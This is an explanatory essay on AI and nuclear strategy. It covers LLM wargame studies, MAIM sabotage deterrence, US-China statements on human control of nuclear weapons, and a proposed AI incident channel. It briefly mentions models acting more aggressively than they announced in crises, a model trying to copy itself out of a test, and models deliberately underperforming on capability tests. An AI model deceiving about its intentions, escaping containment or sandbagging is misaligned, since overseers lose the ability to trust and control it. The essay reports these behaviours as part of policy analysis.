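Researchers have tested how language models act in simulated crises. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) describes an early experiment in which eight copies of a model each ran a fictional country for 14 simulated days, choosing from 27 actions. All five models tested were prone to sudden escalation, in some cases to nuclear use.

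In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) tested three newer models in a more realistic contest, where they played leaders of rival nuclear powers over 21 games and 329 turns. On each turn, both players announced an intention and then secretly chose an action, which could differ from it. The choices ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Occasionally the game replaced a player's choice with a more violent one, and only that player knew it was an accident.

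| Model | Games in which it used tactical nuclear weapons | Games in which it reached the level of strategic nuclear threats | Games in which it reached all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

Both of GPT-5.2's all-out wars resulted from the accident rule, though it had already chosen extreme actions. No model chose any of the eight options for making concessions, even when losing. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its games without a deadline and in every game with one. Payne built the deadlines into the scenarios, so he could not fully separate their effect from that of the rest of each scenario. Still, the result is a reason to worry about AI advice when time is short.

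The games are also relevant to the problem of cheap talk. At low stakes, Claude Sonnet 4's actions matched its announcements 84% of the time, but once the crisis reached nuclear levels, it usually acted more aggressively than it had announced. Its reliability at low stakes was therefore a poor guide to its behavior at high stakes. In Kydd's theory, small goodwill gestures have the same weakness.

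*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) used a much larger and simpler test. Experts wrote 151 scenarios, and eight models from American and Chinese developers recommended an action from a fixed list. The researchers varied the country and the wording and asked each question five times, which produced about 380,000 answers. In the 76 escalation scenarios, each model recommended using nuclear weapons in less than 2% of its answers and making nuclear threats in 8% to 22%.

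GPT-5.2 took part in both studies and looks far more dangerous in Payne's, partly because each game gave it repeated chances to choose nuclear use. A model that chose nuclear use 2% of the time would do so at least once in about 28% of 16-turn games, roughly the average length, which is still well below Payne's 64%. Payne's models were also trying to win a long contest against an opponent that escalated too, whereas Jensen and colleagues asked for one piece of advice at a time, so how officials set up a system may matter as much as which model they buy.

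The models' inconsistency is more troubling in a military adviser than their average answer. All five answers to the same escalation question agreed in only 43% of cases, and in 24% a model recommended a nuclear option on some runs but not on others. Advice also varied with the country. Models chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 31% of answers when advising North Korea and 10% when advising the United States. Some of this variation may reflect real doctrine, and Jensen and colleagues caution against calling it bias. Some answers for China, for example, cited its no-first-use pledge.

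*Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) tested whether the language of a prompt affects how often models recommend a nuclear strike, and Jensen and colleagues report that some models did so far less often when they reasoned in Japanese instead of English. American and Chinese staffs who ask the same model about the same crisis in their own languages could therefore receive different advice.

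Neither study compared the models with human experts facing the same scenarios, and developers have since released newer models. The experiments show that an officer who asks a model once would be wrong to assume it would consistently give the same answer, but they can't predict what a president would do with such advice.

### Threatening to sabotage AI projects

If AI might eventually find the submarines and stop the surviving missiles, a country that is behind has a reason to interfere before its rival gets that far. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), an AI safety researcher and two technology executives, are concerned about superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at nearly all intellectual tasks. They suggest that AI might make the oceans "transparent" and mobile launchers traceable. They propose basing stability on the threat of such interference, an arrangement they call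 mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, after mutual assured destruction. Each state would refrain from an aggressive bid for dominance through AI because it would expect its rivals to sabotage the project.

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) describes how sabotage could escalate from covert cyberattacks and tampering with models to the destruction of data centres or chip factories. It cites American and Israeli cyberattacks on Iran's nuclear programme as a precedent. The arrangement would be stable only if each side could see what the other was doing and disrupt it.

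Critics doubt that either condition would hold. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* argues that outsiders can't easily tell how advanced a rival's project is. A missile silo is visible from space, but a data centre training a dangerous model can look much like one that runs a shopping website. Projects could also become very resistant to cyberattacks and other sabotage. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that deterrence would then rest entirely on the threat of missile strikes, which would be dangerously unstable.

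Under MAIM, a country also has to act before its rival gains dominance, on a guess, whereas a country with a secure nuclear second strike can wait until it is attacked and then retaliate. Suppose a government would lose 100 units if its rival gained dominance and 20 if it sabotaged the rival's project, because sabotage risks war. If sabotage always works, it is the better choice whenever the chance of a real bid for dominance is above 20%. A government that can't tell a real bid from ordinary research will either attack harmless projects or do nothing about a dangerous one.

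*The Jackpot Jinx* makes a related objection, using game theory to argue that MAIM has no stable equilibrium and raises the risk of miscalculation. Wildeford, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, also rejects the comparison with nuclear deterrence. The effects of sabotage may also be temporary, since engineers can repair a data centre or restore a copy of a model. The proposal's defenders can reply that delay is enough, and that states should agree on limits to sabotage because they will be tempted to use it anyway. That is a fair argument for discussing the threat, but it doesn't show that the threat is stabilising.

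In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani discuss how fear of retaliation has made it hard for states to impose their political will on nuclear-armed rivals. As long as China can retaliate, it can lose the AI race without having to submit to the United States, so it has less reason to risk a war by attacking American data centres. A Chinese leader who believed that American AI was about to find his remaining missiles would have a much stronger reason to attack early, even if he was wrong.

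## What US-China talks on AI have produced

The US and Chinese governments have spent very little time discussing AI. Their first official meeting on the subject, in May 2024, lasted one day, and the second did not take place until September 2026. Between the meetings, the two presidents agreed on a single sentence about AI and nuclear weapons.

### Geneva and Lima

Biden and Xi agreed to hold the first talks on AI when they met in California in November 2023. In Geneva on 14 May 2024, officials from the White House and the State Department met a Chinese delegation led by the foreign ministry. The Americans raised concerns about the misuse of AI, including by China, and the Chinese complained about American restrictions on technology. The delegations issued no joint statement and did not meet again before Biden left office.

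Washington also sought a narrower commitment from China, to keep humans in control of nuclear weapons use. The United States, Britain and France had made that pledge in 2022, and in May 2024 a State Department official publicly asked China and Russia to do the same. That September, at a conference in Seoul on military AI, about 60 countries supported a document calling for human control over all actions critical to "informing and executing" decisions about nuclear use. China declined to endorse it.

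Two months later, in Lima, Xi and Biden affirmed the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". They also said that countries should develop military AI prudently and responsibly. Xi may have accepted the Lima wording because it left out the Seoul document's phrase "informing and executing", though China could have had other reasons for not endorsing that document.

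### What the human-control statement covers

A nuclear launch involves several steps, and AI could play a part in each of them.

| Step | What AI could do | Does the 2024 statement require human control? |
|---|---|---|
| Warning | Combine satellite and radar data and report an attack | No |
| Assessment | Estimate the attack's size and purpose | No |
| Options | Propose targets and compare strike plans | No |
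| Decision | Order a launch or hold back | Yes |
| Execution | Transmit the order and prepare the missiles | Unclear |

A leader who approves a computer's recommendation after two minutes has still made the decision. How much protection that offers depends on the earlier steps. Suppose AI-aided warning systems send ten false reports of an attack over several decades, and leaders launch whenever nobody catches the mistake. It would comply with the statement for officers either to check each report against separate sensors or to see only the software's summary. If they catch 99% of the errors with the sensors but only half with the summary, the expected number of mistaken launches is 0.1 in the first case and five in the second.

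Automatic retaliation is another gap in the statement. A leader could switch on a system that would launch nuclear weapons if an attack later destroyed the capital, then argue that a human had made the decision. The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter for a similar purpose, although by most accounts officers in a bunker had to take the last step. The statement also does not cover conventional strikes or cyber operations, so AI could choose the targets for an attack that accidentally cut China's links to its nuclear forces.

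The statement required little change from the United States. In its 2022 nuclear policy review, the US government had already promised to keep a human "in the loop" for actions critical to informing and executing a president's decision, which covers more of the steps in the table than the statement does. In December 2024, Congress declared in law that AI should not weaken the principle that humans must act to carry out a president's nuclear order. The commitment was newer for China, which had made no comparable public pledge with Washington. But the two presidents only affirmed a need, which is weaker than promising an action, and neither bound his successors.

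Nobody outside the two governments could check whether they were complying. Satellite images can show missile silos but not whether a command centre's software requires human approval, and engineers could remove that requirement after an inspector left. Neither country would allow a thorough inspection anyway, because it might reveal how to disable the system.

The lack of verification matters less than usual here, since leaders have their own reasons to keep control of nuclear weapons. Perry World House observes that governments have found it relatively easy to disavow algorithms that launch on their own, though they have not formally renounced them. Washington and Beijing would therefore probably have kept such control even without this promise. The promise was more interesting as a sign that Beijing would discuss nuclear matters. Xi agreed to a sentence about nuclear command four months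 after China suspended the official nuclear talks, perhaps because the sentence was also about AI or because he wanted to end his dealings with Biden on a good note.

### The Beijing and Washington summits

AI returned to the agenda when Trump visited Beijing in May 2026. A Carnegie Endowment essay (2026) published before the trip supported discussing AI because new American models had found security flaws that experts had missed for decades, and Chinese models would probably soon do the same. After the summit, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two countries would "set up a protocol" on best practices for keeping powerful models away from non-state actors (Brookings, *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, 2026).

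China described the agreement more broadly. In Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026), a foreign ministry spokesperson confirmed that the presidents had agreed to a dialogue and spoke of improving AI governance for the common welfare. He did not mention a protocol or non-state actors.

The dialogue began in September, during trade talks the weekend before Xi's state visit to Washington. China's commerce ministry called it the countries' first AI dialogue under their economic and trade consultation mechanism, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Stan (2026) reports in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* that the Americans proposed an alert system for AI incidents serious enough to threaten national security.

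Each government then published its own version of what the presidents had agreed. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both versions.

| | White House text | Chinese text |
|---|---|---|
| Name | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Status | The two countries "established" it | The two sides agree on its "establishment" |
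| Purpose | To exchange views on risks and benefits | The same |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Incident channel | Agreed, for "SI incidents" | Agreed, for "AI incidents" |
| Definition of an incident | None | None |

The differences are small, but the term "super intelligence" (SI) could cause confusion. It is Trump's preferred term for AI in general, and the White House said both sides had agreed to use it (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). The Chinese text doesn't use it, and researchers usually reserve it for systems far more capable than people. An official who read "SI incident" in that sense could decide that almost no incident qualified.

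The protocol that Bessent announced in May does not appear in either government's September text on AI. The presidents committed their governments to talking and to setting up a way to warn each other, but left open whether and when to set rules about what to do with powerful models.

### What happened in November

It was hard to find out even which Chinese officials were in charge. On 8 October, a Bloomberg reporter asked when the dialogue would first meet and whether senior officials would attend. Foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning told him to ask the responsible department, according to the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn. Her ministry had led the Chinese delegation at the Geneva talks in 2024.

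On 10 November, Bessent added that the governments would share methods for testing AI and create a direct channel for alerts about serious incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A week later the talks were still pending. Public statements did not explain who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, as EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) points out.

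Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen on 19 November. By early December, neither government appeared to have announced a separate round of the dialogue, named anyone who attended or said that the incident channel was working. Officials may have met privately, the governments may count the presidents' conversation as the November exchange, or they may have missed the date.

The presidents' conversation produced another statement about human control, but accounts of its content differ. According to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026), Trump told NBC that it would be good to have "at least minimum guardrails" and that he and Xi "didn't get into the definition".

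The next day Bessent told CNBC that the presidents had agreed humans should "always be involved in any military decisions" that AI makes. He went on to say that AI should not be autonomous for "major military actions", and later that no major operation should be launched without a human, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The first commitment would require a person to take part whenever software helped a drone select a truck to hit, while the last would allow a general to order an offensive and leave every later choice of target to machines.

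The Chinese account mentions no agreement on military decisions. *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (Xiong, 2026) gives Xinhua's version, in which Xi said the two countries should coordinate to guard against AI's security risks and ensure that it "always remains under human control". Xi may have agreed with Trump on something more specific in private. But only the American account includes the 2026 statement on military decisions, whereas both governments reported the 2024 statement on nuclear weapons. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) notes that more than a week after the summit, neither side had explained how the reported agreement would work.

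### Who would use an incident channel

The country responsible for an AI accident may be the only one that knows about it, and would have to decide whether to admit it to a rival through the proposed channel. Some people compare the channel to the Cold War hotline between Washington and Moscow, but the comparison leaves out this difficulty.

Suppose an AI agent run by an American company accidentally damages a Chinese network. Telling Beijing would do Washington 10 units of harm through embarrassment and lost secrets. If Washington stays silent and China discovers the damage, there is a 50% chance that China suspects a deliberate attack, which would do Washington 100 units of harm. If an alert would remove that suspicion entirely, Washington is better off sending one only when China has more than a 20% chance of discovering the damage by itself.

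With these numbers, governments would report accidents that their rival was likely to notice and hide the rest. A channel could still prevent a misunderstanding in the cases most likely to start a conflict. It would be much less useful for learning about failures inside a company, such as a model that tried to copy itself out of a test, though both countries could benefit from that information. The governments could make reporting more likely by agreeing not to use a prompt alert as a reason for sanctions or public criticism.

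The receiver would also have to believe the alert, since a government that had attacked on purpose could call it an accident. In 1967 Soviet forces could check Johnson's hotline message about the *Liberty* by watching the American planes. Records of an AI agent's instructions and actions might let the receiver check an alert about an AI incident, if the company kept them and was willing to hand them over. Investigators would also need a way to tell whether the company had altered them.

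Neither government has said how it would deal with private companies, which would usually be the first to know about an AI incident. A hotline between officials can't help if an American company tells its lawyers about an incident and the US government doesn't hear about it until a month later. Chinese officials probably have more power to demand a quick report, but managers who expect punishment have a reason to delay.

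### Ideas from unofficial talks

Experts from the two countries began discussing AI long before their governments did. Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) began working with the Brookings Institution in October 2019, according to CISS's *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (2026). The participants have discussed human oversight of AI-enabled weapons and limits on what those weapons may attack. They have also compared how Americans and Chinese define key AI terms, as the nuclear experts did with their glossary.

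The International Dialogues on AI Safety bring together prominent computer scientists, including Yoshua Bengio from Canada and Andrew Yao from China. The group first met in Britain in October 2023. In Beijing the following March, it proposed "red lines" that no AI system should cross, such as copying itself without permission or helping people make weapons of mass destruction. In Venice in September 2024, it called for national AI safety authorities to cooperate on emergency plans and incident reporting.

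The China-U.S. Green Fund and the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations run a third dialogue, on the digital economy. At its eighth meeting, in Beijing in October 2025, former officials, scholars and people from industry discussed semiconductors, AI and ways to increase contact between the governments, according to the National Committee's *Consensus Agreement* (2025).

The incident channel is the best candidate for an idea that moved from unofficial talks into policy, because the scientists in Venice recommended incident reporting two years before the presidents agreed to it. But no public evidence shows that Bessent or his Chinese counterparts got the idea from the scientists. The hotline was a famous precedent, and a Treasury official worried about AI attacks on banks could have thought of an alert system independently. The scientists had also envisioned technical authorities reporting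 to one another regularly, which goes further than an emergency line.

The 2024 Lima statement on nuclear weapons has a clearer official origin. The United States, Britain and France had made a similar pledge two years earlier, and the United States then asked China to join them. Chinese experts who had discussed human control with Americans for five years may have helped their government understand the request. Their role would have been similar to that of American scientists who helped their Soviet colleagues in the 1960s. Witnesses described how a leading Soviet scientist changed his mind in that case, but nobody has published comparable evidence about the Lima statement.

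The case that experts influenced the decision to hold official talks is a little stronger. The Brookings analysts had been making recommendations for AI cooperation before the May summit. Newsroom America's *Bessent Says US Wants to 'De-Risk, Not Decouple' From China* (2026) reports that Bessent presented the dialogue, along with new boards for trade and investment, at the National Committee's annual dinner. These organisations evidently have access to officials. But Trump and Xi had many other reasons to discuss AI in 2026, so access doesn't show that the experts changed their plans.

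### Why AI might be easier to discuss

China could always argue that openness about nuclear weapons was unfair to the weaker side, because the American stockpile was many times larger. The gap in AI is much smaller, and Chinese companies already publish the weights of many of their leading models, so anyone can download and study them. A government has less to lose by discussing how to test a model that foreigners already have. This reasoning applies much less to military AI, where neither government publishes its systems and outsiders can't tell who is ahead.

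In May, Bessent said that Beijing wanted to discuss guardrails because the United States was ahead in AI, and that keeping this lead was "of utmost importance", according to Lawder (2026), in *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*. If he is right, Beijing should lose interest as Chinese models catch up, but if parity makes talking safer, its interest should grow. The dialogue is only a few months old, so it is too early to tell. China's nuclear record gives some support to the parity argument, since Beijing avoided official nuclear talks for years while it was far behind.

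The two countries' shared enemies are a better reason for optimism. Criminals or terrorists could use AI against both, whereas each country's nuclear weapons mainly threaten the other. The Carnegie Endowment argues that people can misuse a model to cause catastrophic harm anywhere, whether it comes from San Francisco or Shenzhen. Both governments also have reason to fear that an AI system will cause unintended damage. They can discuss these dangers without giving up an advantage over each other, as with nuclear security, which experts from the two countries still discuss productively.

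That common interest has limits. Bessent told CNBC that "dangerous" Chinese models were being used in cyberattacks and that the best defence was for American laboratories to stay ahead. Beijing could take that as an accusation rather than an offer to fight hackers together. If an American model finds a flaw in software that both countries use, American spies may also want to exploit it before anyone tells China.

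Chow (2026), in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, reports that former American officials also argue that the talks give Washington insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities. This argument may help persuade sceptics in Congress. But Chinese participants in nuclear dialogues were already afraid of revealing weaknesses, and Chinese officials who read it may decide to say less about AI.

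### Why the talks might stall again

AI is harder to limit than nuclear warheads because there is no obvious unit to count. A treaty could allow each country 1,000 warheads, and inspectors could at least look for them. A limit on dangerous AI capabilities would have to rely on tests, and a developer could make its model deliberately do badly on them. A new version might also gain an ability that the tests didn't cover.

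The Trump administration doesn't want such limits in any case. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science office, wrote that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", according to Stan's September article. Trump said in Shenzhen that he would not allow strong rules meant to control and suppress the technology, while Xi asked for more coordination on safety. In nuclear talks, the Americans usually asked for restrictions and China, which still had an arsenal to build, refused. The United States now resists limits on AI, a field where it hopes to stay ahead.

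Export controls on chips could also turn the talks into a bargaining tool. Because trade officials run the dialogue, its Chinese leaders are likely the people who complain about those controls. If Beijing wanted to punish Washington for a new restriction, it could easily postpone a meeting on AI, just as it suspended nuclear talks in a dispute over Taiwan.

That did not happen in November 2026, at least in public. On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the United States tightened restrictions on advanced AI chips, including those that Chinese companies rent in overseas data centres. It had also signed a declaration on AI with nine other countries. When a reporter asked whether the declaration would affect the summit, Mao Ning objected to exclusive groupings but said the two sides remained in contact, according to the Chinese business news outlet Yicai. The presidents met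 as planned.

This is mildly encouraging but not a strong test of the AI dialogue. Xi had many reasons to meet Trump, including tariffs and Taiwan, and may not have wanted to spoil a summit that China was hosting. The chip dispute is also far from over. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) reports that analysts regard the new curbs as one of several threats to the thaw. The dialogue has produced little, so threatening to suspend it would not yet give Beijing much leverage. Beijing would be more tempted to suspend it if Washington came to depend on it.

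Some Chinese scholars are more patient. An essay from Fudan University (2026) calls the long-term prospects for cooperation "promising" and credits the May summit with putting AI into a more pragmatic framework for strategic dialogue. That claim will be easier to judge once officials have met several times, including at least once during a serious dispute.

### Starting where AI and nuclear weapons meet

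Perry World House proposes starting with the use of AI in nuclear forces. It thinks agreements on this may be easier to reach than those on other AI problems or on nuclear weapons alone. It has started a project to find measures that Beijing and different leaders in Washington might accept. Concern about AI has created diplomatic momentum that nuclear arms control has lost. China could also take part as one of the two leading AI powers, whereas in nuclear talks it has long felt that it was the weaker party.

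Perry World House argues that slow military adoption would keep an agreement relevant for years, even though AI changes quickly. It also sees an advantage in the role of private companies, because their standards and testing practices are already partly public and governments can refer to them without exposing classified programmes. It acknowledges that governments like to keep their options open while a technology is new, but thinks people often exaggerate this obstacle.

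The reply about private companies is persuasive for language models that might advise commanders. Jensen and colleagues have published a test of how such models behave in nuclear crises, and each government could secretly run a similar test on its own systems. The two governments could then compare methods without exchanging results, which fits Bessent's plan to share ways of testing AI. The reply is less persuasive for software that interprets early-warning data, because military contractors design it and its accuracy is secret.

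A useful first step would be to extend the 2024 statement to the stages before a decision. The two governments could agree, for example, that officers will confirm any AI report of a nuclear attack with sensors that do not depend on the same software. Neither could verify the other's compliance, but each has a strong reason to comply whatever the other does, because a false alarm in Beijing endangers Americans and could easily kill Chinese people too. They could start with the "fail-safe" reviews that experts discussed in November.

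China refused the broader wording in Seoul, which suggests that this would be harder to obtain than the Lima sentence. It would also need different negotiators, because Bessent and his Chinese counterparts handle tariffs and chips and have no authority over the officers who run either country's warning systems.
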